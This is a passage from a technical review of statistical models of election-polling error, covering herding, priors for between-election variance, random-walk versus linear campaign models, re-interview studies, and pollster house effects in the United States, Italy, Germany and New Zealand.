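Cademartori therefore added herding to the model. Before publishing, a firm moves its result some fraction of the way toward a target, its idea of the current consensus. The fit improved, but only about 5% of simulated data sets varied as little as the real polls. Cademartori then checked the fit separately for different parameter values. It was better where firms herded more strongly and where their targets were less scattered, which the overall figure did not show. Nothing known in advance justified assuming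 stronger herding, but a consensus should resemble recent polls, so Cademartori required each target to be close to the average of the polls from the preceding days. This raised the share from about 5% to nearly 30%. The estimated amount of herding rose too, although its own prior had not changed, because strong herding went together with tightly clustered targets in the fitted model.

### Priors for a spread estimated from few groups

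When elections are few, the estimate of σ_c also depends on its prior. Gelman (2006) reports in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* that a flat prior on the standard deviation usually works well with five or more groups, which here are elections. With three or four, it tends to give estimates that are too high. With one or two, the posterior isn't a valid probability distribution, because it puts infinite weight on very large values.

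Gelman's example was a set of experiments on coaching for the SAT, an American university admission test. With eight schools and a flat prior, the data supported a spread in coaching effects between schools of up to about 20 test points. With only the first three schools, the posterior for that spread extended well beyond 100 points, which is implausibly large for coaching. A half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and declines slowly, removed most of that tail with little effect on smaller values.

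The next table repeats this comparison, assuming the analyst observes the common errors exactly and they have a mean of zero and a root mean square of 2 points. It shows the median and 95% interval for σ_c in points. The half-normal prior has a scale of 5 points, close to the one Shirani-Mehr and colleagues used.

| Elections | Flat prior | Half-normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 (1.3 to 15.4) | 2.6 (1.2 to 6.9) |
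| 5 | 2.4 (1.3 to 6.4) | 2.3 (1.3 to 5.2) |
| 20 | 2.1 (1.6 to 3.0) | 2.1 (1.6 to 3.0) |

The prior affects the upper limit most, and that limit determines how much probability a forecast gives to a very large miss. The half-normal prior more than halves the limit when there are three elections, but the choice of prior hardly matters when there are twenty.

Group data can never rule out a spread of zero, since noise alone could have produced the differences between groups. Gelman therefore advised against the inverse-gamma prior, which many analysts had used with tiny parameter values because they believed it was neutral. If the true spread may be small, the results depend strongly on how tiny those values are. In the eight-school example, the posterior nearly reproduced the prior.

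The evidence against the inverse-gamma prior is mixed. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found less bias in most simulation settings with half-t priors, a family that includes the half-Cauchy. But inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals that contained the true value about as often. By 2018, Gelman had moved away from flat priors as well, and he favoured a half-normal with a scale of 1 in his blog post *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*. That scale suits standardised data, but 1 on the log-odds scale is nearly 25 points of vote share, so the prior would be almost flat for polls.

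Political scientists have had a similar debate about surveys that cover few countries. Stegmueller (2013), in *How Many Countries for Multilevel Modeling*, simulated such data and found that with fewer than about 20 countries, standard maximum-likelihood methods gave biased coefficients and intervals that were too narrow. Bayesian methods did better. The bias arose because every simulation started from the same random seed, and it disappears with different seeds. The intervals really were too narrow, because maximum likelihood underestimates the variance between groups, by 20% on average in the simplest case with five groups, and most software then uses a normal distribution where a t distribution is appropriate. Correcting both problems can give accurate intervals for a coefficient with only five groups.

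Multilevel models have no fixed minimum number of groups, but this helps election forecasters only a little. They need the between-election variance itself, and an accurate interval for a variance estimated from five elections is very wide. Only information from outside those elections can narrow it.

Gelman distinguishes the spread of the groups in the data from the spread of the population they came from. If the errors of five past elections are known exactly, their root mean square has no uncertainty, and the wide interval applies only to elections in general, including the next one. The average common errors that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues report describe the races in their data, which is one reason those averages have posterior standard deviations of 0.1 points or less. That precision doesn't extend to the error in a future election year.

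### Whether state races count as extra elections

The United States seems to escape the shortage, because dozens of states vote on the same day. How much the extra races help depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If S races in one year have errors with a mean of zero and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the squared errors have a correlation of ρ². For estimating the variance, the S races are then worth

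$$\frac{S}{1+(S-1)\rho^2}$$

independent ones. The 179 presidential races in the data of Shirani-Mehr and colleagues come from four elections, or about 45 a year. With a correlation of 0.2 they would be worth 65 independent races, and with 0.5 only 15. Contests for different offices in one state overlap too. At a correlation of 0.5, the top of the range that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found, three contests in a state are worth two.

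These figures apply to the total error of a state's polls, which has a part specific to the state and a part common to the whole country. Extra states provide new draws only of the state part. The national part has one draw per election year, so the four presidential elections provide only four. A model that treats state races as independent can accurately estimate how far a typical state's polls will miss and still badly understate the chance that all the states' polls miss together.

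A few election years also can't determine the 1,225 separate correlations between the errors of 50 states. The forecasters behind *The Economist*'s model built these correlations from the states' demographic and political similarities, then mixed them with a pattern in which all states are equally correlated. They used their judgement to give the similarities a weight of three quarters, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has systematically validated this way of specifying the correlations.

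## Telling a polling error from a change of opinion, 2022 to 2023

Suppose a poll gives a party 53% thirty days before an election in which it wins 50%. The poll may have been 3 points too high when it was taken, or it may have been right and the party lost 3 points in the final month. In their review of the American polls of 2016, Kennedy et al. (2018) call a miss "projection error" when it arises because voters moved after an accurate poll. Some cases fit neither description. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* that respondents may answer sincerely but wrongly predict what they will do.

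A pollster who mistakes a change of opinion for a polling error may try to correct methods that were sound. A forecaster who makes the same mistake will expect polls taken just before the next election to be less accurate than they are. Tierney and Volfovsky tried to separate opinion change from polling error with a model in which support can vary during the campaign but must end at the election result.

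### Three assumptions about the campaign

Tierney and Volfovsky compare three models. All three treat a poll's noise as sampling error plus excess variance, and they differ only in p_i, the poll's expected value. The static model assumes that opinion does not change at all:

$$p_i = v_e + c_e$$

The linear model, which Shirani-Mehr and colleagues used for 608 state races, adds a straight-line trend on the log-odds scale:

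$$\text{logit}(p_i) = \text{logit}(v_e) + c_e + b_e t_i$$

The random-walk model replaces the line with a path that can bend:

$$p_i = \theta_{e,t_i} + c_e, \qquad \theta_{e,0} = v_e, \qquad \theta_{e,t+1} \sim N(\theta_{e,t},\ \omega_e^2)$$

t counts days before the election, so the walk starts at the known result and runs backwards into the campaign. Jackman's model of the Australian campaign uses the same kind of walk, also anchored to the known result. Tierney and Volfovsky apply this kind of walk to hundreds of races at once, with one common error per race instead of a separate bias for each firm. They partially pool the common errors, the daily drifts ω_e and the excess variances across races.

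Tierney and Volfovsky could model support in percentage points instead of log-odds because the random walk stays between 0 and 100% in practice. A shared error of 2 points is then 2 points in every state, however lopsided the race.

The models also differ in how much late movement they allow. In a random walk with a typical daily drift of 0.3 points, support moves by about 0.3√t points in t days, which is 0.6 points in four days and 2.4 in 64. In a linear trend with a typical slope of 0.05 points a day, as in the Spanish worked example, it moves by 0.2 points in four days and 3.2 in 64. The random walk therefore allows more change than the linear trend in the last days of a campaign, but less over several months.

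### How a poll's weight depends on its age

The random-walk model treats the gap between one poll and the result as the sum of three parts:

$$y_i - v_e = c_e + (\theta_{e,t_i} - v_e) + \varepsilon_i$$

The middle part is the movement of opinion between the poll and the vote. It adds up t_i independent daily steps, so its variance is t_iω². If the noise has variance σ² and the common error has a prior with mean zero and variance σ_c², the best estimate of the common error from this poll alone is

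$$\hat c_e = w_i\,(y_i - v_e), \qquad w_i = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma^2 + t_i\,\omega^2}$$

The weight w_i is the common error's share of the total variance. The same rule gives shares for noise and movement, so the whole miss can be divided among the three. The next table shows this division for noise of 2 points, a daily drift of 0.3 and a prior standard deviation of 2 for the common error.

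| Days before the vote | Common error | Movement of opinion | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 64 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

If a poll misses by 3 points, the model attributes 1.4 points to the common error when the poll is four days old on election day, and 0.9 points when it is 64 days old. The static model has no drift, so it would attribute 1.5 points in both cases (a weight of 0.50).

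The weights depend on ω, which the model has to learn from the polls. It can do so because noise and drift leave different patterns. The squared difference between two polls of the same race is on average

$$E\big[(y_i - y_k)^2\big] = 2\sigma^2 + \omega^2\,|t_i - t_k|$$

Noise adds the same amount to the average squared difference between two polls however far apart they are, while drift adds more as the interval grows. In the example, the average is 8 for two polls on the same day and 13.4 for two polls 60 days apart. If polls months apart differ no more than polls from the same week, the estimated drift is small and old polls keep most of their weight. In a volatile campaign, their weight falls quickly. With a drift of 1 point a day, a poll 64 days out would have a weight of 0.06.

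### Why many early polls add little

Averaging 20 polls from the same day removes most of their noise but none of the later movement of opinion, which is the same for all 20. Conditional on the common error, two polls have covariance ω² min(t_i, t_k), because they share every daily step in opinion between the later poll and the election.

The average of twenty polls taken 64 days before the vote has a variance of 4/20 + 5.76, or 5.96, around the result plus the common error. The weight on their average miss is 0.40, and more polls from that day could not raise it above 0.41. An analyst who treated the drift as independent between polls, rather than shared, would calculate 0.89. For twenty polls taken four days before the vote, the correct weight is 0.88.

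Early polls are even less useful when there are also late ones. With one poll 64 days before the election and one four days before, and no prior information about the common error, the model gives the early poll 30% of the weight. With 20 polls on each date, the early group gets 3%, because the late group shows where the polls stood at the end.

Let z_t = θ_t + c_e, the level the polls would show on day t without noise. Because c_e is constant, z also follows a random walk, and on election day it equals v_e + c_e. With a flat prior, the estimate of the common error is therefore the polling average, carried forward to election day, minus the result. The multilevel prior pulls this estimate toward the average error of the other races. Tierney and Volfovsky use the same sum, z_t, to make their computation run better.

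### Pennsylvania in 2008 and Florida in 2016

The data cover five presidential elections, from 2004 to 2020, and Senate races from 1992 to 2020. Tierney and Volfovsky kept polls from the last 100 days. Only 43% of those came from the final 21 days, the window Shirani-Mehr and colleagues used, and 19% from the final week. To test how much the choice of window matters, Tierney and Volfovsky fitted each model 60 times, widening the window from the last day alone to all 100 days.

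In Pennsylvania in 2008, many early polls showed strong support for the Republican, John McCain, and the polls swung widely over the 100 days before the election. As the window lengthened to include earlier polls, the static model estimated a statistically significant bias toward McCain, and the linear model estimated one toward the Democrat, Barack Obama. The random-walk estimate hardly changed.

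Oddly, adding polls that favoured the Republican led the linear model to estimate a bias toward the Democrat. To see how this happens, suppose the polls put a party 6 points above its eventual result 90 days before the vote, and exactly at its result 30, 20 and 10 days before, with 20 polls on each date. The static model averages the misses and estimates a common error of +1.5 points. The linear model fits a straight line to the same misses, which has to be steep to come near the early polls and so falls to −1.5 by election day. The random walk, with a drift of 0.3 points a day, gives 0.0, which matches the accurate polls of the last month.

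Florida in 2016 was a milder case. Opinion shifted late toward Donald Trump, and the last polls were fairly accurate. With ten days of polls, all three models had 95% intervals that included zero error. With longer windows, the static and linear models gave increasingly high probabilities that the polls had overstated Hillary Clinton's support, while the random-walk model still put most of the weight on the late polls.

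Exit-poll figures in the *2016 Election Polling Report* (American Association for Public Opinion Research [AAPOR], 2023) support the idea of a late shift in Florida. About 11% of the state's voters said they had decided in the final week, and they favoured Trump by 17 points, while those who had decided earlier favoured Clinton by 1 point. AAPOR estimates that the late deciders added 2 points to Trump's margin, or 1 point of vote share.

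### How much the choice of model matters

In 67 of 221 state-level presidential contests (30%), the linear model gave different answers about which candidate the polls had favoured, depending on the window. The random-walk model's answer changed in 17%. When Tierney and Volfovsky varied the window only between 14 and 28 days, the linear model's estimates had a wider range than the random-walk model's in 75% of presidential contests and 82% of Senate races.

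In the February 2023 revision of their preprint, Tierney and Volfovsky describe the random-walk estimates as remarkably consistent across windows but do not count the reversals. The journal version, published online in July 2024, adds the reversal rates of 30% and 17%. It still describes the estimates as insensitive to the window, which is too strong for a model whose estimates reverse direction in one contest in six. Many of those reversals may be harmless, since an estimate near zero can change sign after a tiny movement. The regression results are the same in both versions.

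Those regressions compare the two models' estimates of the common error race by race. The linear estimate rises by 1.11 to 1.13 points for each one-point increase in the random-walk estimate in presidential contests, and by about 1.25 points in Senate races. The conclusion that earlier estimates were too extreme by 10% and 25%, respectively, is based on these slopes.

The conclusion does not hold for every race, because the regressions also have a positive constant. In the simplest version for presidential contests, with positive errors meaning that the polls overstated the Republican, the fitted line is

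$$\hat c_{\text{linear}} = 0.28 + 1.13\,\hat c_{\text{walk}}$$

If the random-walk model estimates that polls overstated the Republican by 2 points, the line predicts a linear estimate of 2.5. If they overstated the Democrat by 2 points, it predicts the same figure, 2.0, and if by 1 point, it predicts 0.8. The linear estimate is therefore more extreme than the random-walk estimate for errors in the Republican's favour, but for errors in the Democrat's favour it is more extreme only for large ones.

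The reported standard errors on the slopes, 0.003 or 0.004, are also too small to trust. The presidential regressions have 3,186 observations, but these come from only about 212 contests, each entered for up to 15 windows, and contests in the same year share errors.

A slope above 1 can't show which model is closer to the truth either, because nobody observes the true common error. The random-walk model gives less weight to old misses and so shrinks its estimates more. It should do this if opinion really drifts, but it would also do so if it overestimated the drift. The main evidence for the random-walk model comes from races such as Pennsylvania, where a straight line clearly fits the polls badly.

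The models differ most in their estimates of excess variance. For presidential polls, the linear model's excess margin of error is two to three times as large as the random walk's. That margin is proportional to τ, so the variance τ² is four to nine times as large. Both models estimate more excess variance for Senate polls than for presidential polls, but the gap between the models is smaller. When opinion doesn't change in a straight line, the polls' distance from the linear model's line adds to its estimate of excess variance.

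For a poll of ordinary size, the change has less effect than these ratios suggest, because most of the poll's standard deviation comes from sampling error. The presidential estimates of Shirani-Mehr and colleagues imply a τ of about 0.9 points. Reducing τ to 0.4 points lowers the standard deviation of a poll of 800 people from 2.0 points to 1.8.

### What the random walk still gets wrong

A swing after the last poll still looks like a polling error, as it does in Jackman's model. If 20 polls taken two days before the vote miss by an average of 3 points, and the daily drift, ω, is 0.3 points, the model attributes only 0.1 points of the miss to movement in opinion. An equal split between error and movement would require an ω of 1.4 points a day, but the polls can't yield an estimate that high if opinion was stable earlier in the campaign.

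The model also assumes that the common error stays constant throughout the campaign. The polls measure only the sum of support and error, so the model treats any change in the error as a change in support. If a candidate has a bad debate and discouraged supporters stop answering surveys for two weeks, the candidate's poll numbers fall and then recover even though nobody has changed sides. The random walk follows the polls, so the model estimates a drop and recovery in support that didn't happen.

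The model has no house effects. If a firm that leans 1.5 points toward one party polls first and a firm that leans 1.5 points toward the other polls later, the difference looks like a 3-point movement in opinion. Some of the excess variance that the random walk removes may therefore come from differences between firms rather than drift. The firms that poll last also have the most influence on the estimated common error. Tierney and Volfovsky acknowledge that their error term describes a typical poll of each race. They suggest splitting it by firm or interview method, though this would leave less data for estimating each part.

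AAPOR compared five national tracking polls over the last three weeks of the 2016 campaign. Clinton's lead in the ABC News/Washington Post poll fell sharply in late October and then recovered, while her lead in the IBD/TIPP poll rose modestly in late October and fell in November. A random walk fitted to one of these polls would show a different campaign trend from one fitted to the other, although the average of all five polls ended up matching Clinton's popular-vote margin of 2 points.

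Another limitation is that, as in the linear model, any tendency of undecided voters to favour one candidate becomes part of the common error. Tierney and Volfovsky discuss this only in the journal version.

### Asking the same voters twice

Better evidence on late swings has to come from voters. Exit polls ask people when they decided how to vote, and Kennedy and colleagues compared those answers with the errors of state polls from the last two weeks of the 2016 campaign. All figures in the next table, except those in the first column, are in points of margin.

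| | Decided in final week | Trump's lead among them | Trump's gain from late deciders | Polls' average overstatement of Clinton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 14% | 29 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Pennsylvania | 15% | 17 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Michigan | 13% | 11 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

If voters accurately reported when they decided, late deciders explain about two thirds of the miss in Wisconsin and two fifths in Michigan. But Kennedy and colleagues caution that people are poor at remembering when they decided. Pennsylvania also suggests a polling error, because voters there who had decided before the final week already favoured Trump by 2 points, while the polls had Clinton about 3 points ahead.

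A callback study avoids the problem of memory by interviewing the same people before and after the election. It divides a poll's error into two parts:

$$\text{poll} - \text{result} = (\text{answers before} - \text{answers after}) + (\text{answers after} - \text{result})$$

The same people answer both interviews, so a shortage of one side's supporters in the sample cannot explain a change in their answers. The shortage does affect the gap between the later answers and the result.

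In the week after the 2016 election, Pew Research Center re-interviewed 1,254 voters from its August and October surveys. Clinton led by 6 points in the pre-election answers and by 4 in the post-election answers, and she won the popular vote by 2. Changed answers and an unrepresentative sample therefore each account for about 2 points of the 4-point gap between the pre-election lead and the result. The 6-point lead includes some people who later did not vote, but the unweighted answers of the 1,254 voters alone show a similar fall, from 6.5 points to 4.2.

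About 11% of the voters gave a different answer the second time, close to the average of 12% in Pew's studies since 2000. In earlier years the changes had mostly cancelled out, but in 2016 the people who changed favoured Trump by 16 points. Hardly anyone switched between the two main candidates. Most of Trump's gain came from people who had named another candidate, often the Libertarian Gary Johnson, or had given no preference.

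Re-interviewing the same people also measures a swing far more precisely than comparing separate polls, because the nine in ten respondents who do not change their answers add almost no noise to the estimate. A rough calculation from Pew's figures, ignoring weighting, gives the 2.3-point fall a standard error of 1.0 points. Two separate samples of the same size would give a standard error of 3.7 points, too large to detect a fall of 2.3.

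A callback study can't distinguish a real change of mind from an untrue earlier answer. AAPOR notes that someone who hid support for Trump in October and admitted it after his victory would look the same as someone who decided late. Pew's study also measures change since August for some respondents, a much longer period than the last week of the campaign.

In the British re-interviews of 2015, the average movement across six firms was only 0.6 points toward the Conservatives. For Opinium's *No evidence of a late swing*, the firm sent a survey on election day to everyone who had said in a recent poll that they were likely to vote, and asked them to complete it only after voting. About 4,500 did. The *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* also used the re-interviews to reject deliberate misreporting as an explanation, since people who had hidden a Conservative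 vote would have had to keep hiding it after the party won.

A count of late deciders is much weaker evidence than a re-interview, but it can show how large a late swing could have been. In the 2024 American exit poll, 4% of voters said they had decided in the last three days, and they favoured Trump by 47% to 41%, according to Research World's *The US Pre-Election Polls*. Had they split evenly, his margin would have been 0.2 points smaller. Pasek and colleagues found that polls from the last two weeks had overstated Democratic margins by 2.7 points, so decisions in those three days explain very little of the error.

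The midterms of November 2026 leave more room for a late swing. Political Wire's *Nearly One in Five Midterm Voters Decided Late* (2026) reports a YouGov Blue poll in which 17% of voters said they had decided in the final week. It does not report which party they chose. If the other 83% favoured the Democrats by 9 points, as the final polls did, the late deciders would have had to favour them by 38 points to produce a national margin of 14. The gap between late and early deciders would then be 29 points, nearly as large as in Wisconsin in 2016 and far above the 6 points in that year's national exit poll.

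Morris has evidence that voters did not move that much. In a poll from 13 to 19 October, 9% of the 2024 Trump voters who said they would definitely vote backed Democrats for the House, compared with 7% in a survey of people who actually voted. Among Kamala Harris's voters the figure was 97% in both, and among people who had not voted in 2024 it was 70% and then 71%. Preferences within each group barely changed in the last two weeks, which fits Morris's view that the polls misjudged who would turn out. However, the two surveys interviewed different people, so voters could have switched in opposite directions without changing these percentages.

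## How large and how stable firm biases are: Italy and Germany, 2022 to 2023

The random-walk model of Tierney and Volfovsky leaves out house effects, and how much this matters depends on how large these effects are and how long they last. In Spain, Garcia Montalvo and colleagues found modest house effects and larger common errors. Two later studies of multiparty countries reached opposite conclusions. De Stefano and colleagues found that differences between Italian firms were at least as large as the noise in their polls, while Selb and colleagues found little evidence of house effects in Germany. The disagreement comes partly from the models, because the two studies compared house effects with different things and assumed that they last for different lengths of time.

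### An Italian model without the election result

De Stefano and colleagues wanted to know how much of the variation among polls comes from the firms. For one party, their equation is

$$y_i = z_{t_i} + s_i\,(h_j + \varepsilon_i), \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{z_{t_i}(1-z_{t_i})}{n_i}}$$

Here z_t is again latent support plus the common error, θ_t + c_e, and follows a random walk on the log-odds scale. The term s_i is the standard error of a random sample of the poll's size. The model expresses both the house effect and the noise as multiples of s_i, so that they can be compared across large and small parties. In a poll of 1,000 people, a house effect of 1 is 1.4 percentage points for a party with 25% of the vote and 0.6 points for a party with 4%.

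This scaling also makes a firm's lean shrink as its samples grow. The 1.4 points would become 0.7 in a poll of 4,000, although calling more people doesn't reduce the bias from a bad list of telephone numbers. Most of the Italian polls had about 1,000 respondents, so the flaw probably does little harm.

House effects have a separate spread for each party, and the noise has a separate spread for each firm.

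The election result does not appear anywhere in the model, so nothing separates θ from c_e, and h_j is only a relative house effect.

De Stefano and colleagues deliberately left out the election result, because working back from it to support on the day of a poll requires assuming how opinion moved in between. In Italy that interval is long, because the law bans publishing polls in the last 15 days before an election. The last polls in their data came 18 days before the vote in 2006 and 19 days before in 2008. With a drift of 0.3 points a day, support typically moves by 1.3 points in that time.

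### House effects in three Italian elections

The data are 46 polls by six firms from 2006, 46 by eight firms from 2008 and 89 by fourteen firms from 2013. The 2013 figure includes 15 polls that circulated unofficially during the ban and may be less reliable.

In all three elections, the variance of the house effects was similar to or larger than the variance of the noise within firms. If the two are equal, half of the variation around the trend depends on which firm took the poll. De Stefano and colleagues also fitted the model to simulated random samples with no house effects, to check that it would not estimate large ones. In those data, the noise had the larger variance.

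The real polls also varied less within each firm than the simulated ones did, and less than random samples should. In practice, most Italian firms fill quotas of respondents instead of sampling at random, and they weight the answers heavily. Both methods can make a firm's results vary less without making them more accurate.

House effects were larger in 2008 than in 2006, and larger again in 2013, when the new Five Star Movement won 25.6% of the vote. De Stefano and colleagues suspect that the cause is weighting by past vote, in which a firm adjusts its sample to match the previous election result. A new party has no previous voters to match, so each firm has to improvise a correction. Firms can also overcorrect. French polls understated support for Jean-Marie Le Pen, the National Front's presidential candidate, in 2002, then overstated it in 2007 after firms adjusted for the earlier error.

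Only some of the four firms that polled at least two of the elections kept the same lean. SWG's figures were higher than the other firms' for the Northern League and lower for Silvio Berlusconi's party in all three elections. Ipr's pattern was similar from year to year except for the Democratic Party in 2008. The other two firms had no consistent pattern, so adjusting their figures for previous house effects could easily have made the figures worse.

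Partial pooling complicates comparisons between firms. Ipsos had small estimated house effects in 2006, but it published few polls, so the model pulled them strongly toward zero. Tecnè had the smallest estimated house effects in 2013 even though it published two to four times as many polls as the others, so it probably was close to the average.

### Eight German elections

Selb and colleagues extended the model that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues had used for American state races. For party k in poll i, their equations are

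$$\log \pi_{ik} = \log v_{ek} + c_{ek} + h_{jk} + f_{ek}(t_i), \qquad p_{ik} = \frac{\pi_{ik}}{\sum_m \pi_{im}}$$

The second equation rescales the parties' shares to add up to 100%. As in the American model, c measures an absolute error. Because the data cover whole parliamentary terms, over which a straight trend line would fit badly, f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. Selb and colleagues divided each term into tenths, about five months each in a normal term, and gave every party its own curve in every election. They calculated the common error on election day by extending the curve to t = 0.

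Their model also treats noise differently:

$$\log \sigma_{ik}^2 = \log\frac{p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})}{n_i} + \varphi_{ek}$$

Polls scatter more than random samples would when φ is positive, and less when it is negative. The American model allows only extra scatter.

The data are 5,240 national polls by nine firms, covering the eight elections from 1994 to 2021. CDU/CSU is the alliance of Christian Democratic parties, SPD is the Social Democrats, and FDP is the liberals.

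| | CDU/CSU | SPD | Greens | FDP | Left | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute common error (points) | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Same, as a percentage of the party's vote | 10 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 17 |
| Variance of polls, relative to random sampling | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

The polls were furthest off for the Christian Democrats, though not relative to the party's size. The worst miss was in 2005, when every firm greatly overstated the party's support. On average, the variance was 2.3 times what random sampling would produce, so a realistic margin of error for noise alone would be about 1.5 times the usual one.

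House effects were small compared with these common errors and did not match the firms' supposed ties to parties. Telephone, face-to-face and online polls did not differ clearly. The newer online firms seemed to have especially small house effects, but Selb and colleagues warn that partial pooling may explain this, because those firms had fewer polls.

The last polls of 2021 provide a check that needs no model. Jandura and de Haas, in *Zwischen Tür und Tab*, list the final figures and sample sizes of eight firms. The next table compares the spread between the firms with the spread expected from random samples of those sizes, in percentage points.

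| | Result | Average of the firms | Standard deviation between firms | Expected from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 24.1 | 22.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| SPD | 25.7 | 25.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Greens | 14.8 | 15.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| FDP | 11.5 | 11.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| AfD | 10.3 | 10.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Left | 4.9 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

For every party except the SPD, the firms differed about as much as random samples would. This suggests that house effects were small, unless weighting had reduced the sampling noise. The firms agreed more closely on the SPD than random samples usually would. Agreement that close would occur by chance about 1% of the time for a single party, and roughly 6% of the time for at least one of six.

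### Why the two studies disagree

De Stefano and colleagues compared house effects with noise, while Selb and colleagues compared them with common errors. For a party with 10% support, sampling error in a poll of 1,000 people has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so a 1-point house effect is about as large as the noise but much smaller than the 3.2-point common error for the Christian Democrats. De Stefano and colleagues could not compare house effects with common errors because their model leaves out the election result.

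The Italian model estimates new house effects for each election, while the German model gives each firm a single house effect per party for all of 1994 to 2021. If a firm's lean changes during that period, the German model estimates its average and treats departures from that average as noise.

The leans of some German firms did change. Gregor's *Analyzing bias in opinion polls with R* compared each firm with the median of all firms in each quarter. Forsa's figures for the SPD were close to the median before the 2005 election and then about 2 points below it for six years. If a firm leaned by −2 points in 25% of its polls and had no lean in the rest, the German model would estimate a house effect of −0.5 points, and the changes would add 0.75 squared points to the variance of the firm's polls. In a poll of 1,500 people with the SPD at 30%, the model's variance exceeds that of a random sample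 by about 2.3 squared points, so changing leans could make up a noticeable part of the excess.

Forsa's lean was also clear within one campaign. In *Example*, Arzheimer compared 152 polls by six firms from January to September 2013 with the election result, after allowing for time. Forsa's figures for the SPD were 0.16 lower on the log-odds scale, or about 3 points lower, than those of four other firms. Forsa had accused Infratest dimap of inflating support for the SPD, but Infratest's figures did not differ measurably from those of the same four firms.

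Some apparent house effects depend on which figures the analyst chooses. Forschungsgruppe Wahlen publishes its raw results alongside a "projection" that takes account of long-term party loyalties. Arzheimer used the raw results and found the firm to be the least accurate of the six. Gregor found that the firm had overstated the Christian Democrats by about 5 points for almost four years. If his data include the raw series, most of this house effect may disappear in the projections.

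Weighting by past vote could explain a real difference between the countries. Suppose an electorate split evenly between two parties last time, and 95% of each party's voters stay with it. In a random sample of 1,000 people, a party's share has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If the firm weights the two groups of past voters to their correct sizes, chance affects only how many people in each group switch, and the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. The weighting does not reduce sampling error for a new party that draws equally from both groups.

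Firms that weight this way should agree closely while the parties stay the same, and differ more when a new one appears. Germany also had a new party, the right-wing Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), founded in 2013. In the final polls of 2017, which Arzheimer compiled, the firms' figures for the AfD had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, compared with about 0.8 expected from samples of 1,500. By 2021 the spread was no larger than expected. This fits the explanation, but with eight polls, an excess of that size could easily be chance.

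German firms may also have used more similar methods. Schnell (2014), in *The Accuracy of Pre-Election Polling of German General Elections*, reports that most used random telephone samples, with Allensbach as the exception. Similar methods would produce small house effects and large shared errors, and Selb and colleagues also interpret their results this way. Fitting the Italian model to one German election at a time would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models, but neither study did this.

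### A change of method in New Zealand

When an analyst knows that a firm has changed its method, a model can include the change directly. In 2017 the New Zealand firm Reid Research began to interview a quarter of its sample online, having previously used only landline telephones. freerangestats.info's *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) added one term per party to a random-walk model similar to Jackman's:

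$$y_i \sim N(\theta_{t_i} + d_j + g\,x_i,\ \sigma_i^2)$$

The variable x_i equals 1 for Reid Research polls from 2017 and 0 for all other polls, so g is the change in Reid Research's bias. The data start with the 2011 election and include six firms. The model anchors support at the elections and assumes that the other five firms' biases stayed the same.

After the change, Reid Research's figures for the governing National Party were about 1.5 points higher than the model would otherwise predict (interval roughly 0 to 3), and its figures for Labour were about 1 point lower. The firm overstated the Greens by about 2 points before 2017 and by about half that after the change. It understated New Zealand First by about 1.5 points both before and after. A correction held constant over the whole period would therefore have been wrong for National, Labour and the Greens.

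The estimate cannot prove that online interviewing caused the change, because x_i would also include the effect of anything else that affected the firm's polls in 2017. It also had little effect on the forecast, since Reid Research was only one of several firms. This approach has a practical advantage over the German model, which would have averaged the old and new biases, but it works only when someone outside the firm knows the date of the change.

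### Why polls converge before an election

House effects can also change within a campaign. To test this, De Stefano and colleagues replaced each constant house effect with a smooth curve for the 2013 Italian data. The spread between firms fell over time for the two largest established parties and for Scelta Civica, a new centrist party. For the other five parties, the data were consistent with no change. The analysis left out the unofficial polls, so it shows convergence only between about 50 and 20 days before the vote, not in the final days.

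Firms' results may converge as voters make up their minds, because it then matters less how each firm treats undecided respondents. Firms may also adjust their results to match their competitors', or stop slanting early figures for propaganda. De Stefano and colleagues list these possibilities but conclude that the firms adjusted their results toward one another's. Their model cannot show this, since it measures only the size of the differences between firms.

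American pollsters had the same debate after the 2008 presidential election, when national polls that had disagreed in October converged in the last days. *Explaining the Convergence Mystery* (Moore, 2008) divided the explanations into changes in firms' methods and changes in voters' certainty. *The Experts Reply on the Poll Convergence Mystery* (Kennedy, 2008, in Survey Practice) collected the views of five survey specialists. One of them, Micheline Blum, tracked six organisations that had published results far from the rest in the week of 21 to 27 October. Two released no poll in the last three days, and two assigned their undecided voters in a way that moved their results toward the average. Only the other two published late polls that were closer to those of other firms without such an adjustment.

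Blum's count suggests that much of the convergence came from how firms handled undecided voters and which firms were still polling. Another contributor, Don Dresser, pointed out that some firms increased their final samples from about 1,200 to 2,400 people, which alone reduces sampling error by 29%.

Even when voters have made up their minds, independent random polls should still vary by at least as much as sampling error predicts. In 2012 the political scientist Drew Linzer measured how far American state polls were from his model's estimate of support for Barack Obama. Votamatic's *Pollsters May Be Herding* reports that the average distance fell from 1.5 points in May to 0.9 just before the election, although sample sizes had not increased. Random samples of 800 people should miss the true level of support by 1.4 points on average, and an average miss of 0.9 would require samples of about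 2,000. The polls' distances from true support may have been slightly larger than those Linzer measured, because his model used the same polls to make its estimate.

German polls show a similar pattern. Bauer, Bender and colleagues (2018), in *KOALA*, compared 20 surveys by Emnid and Forsa and found that the two firms' results differed less than independent samples would. They calculated the correlation ρ from

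$$\text{Var}(y_A - y_B) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

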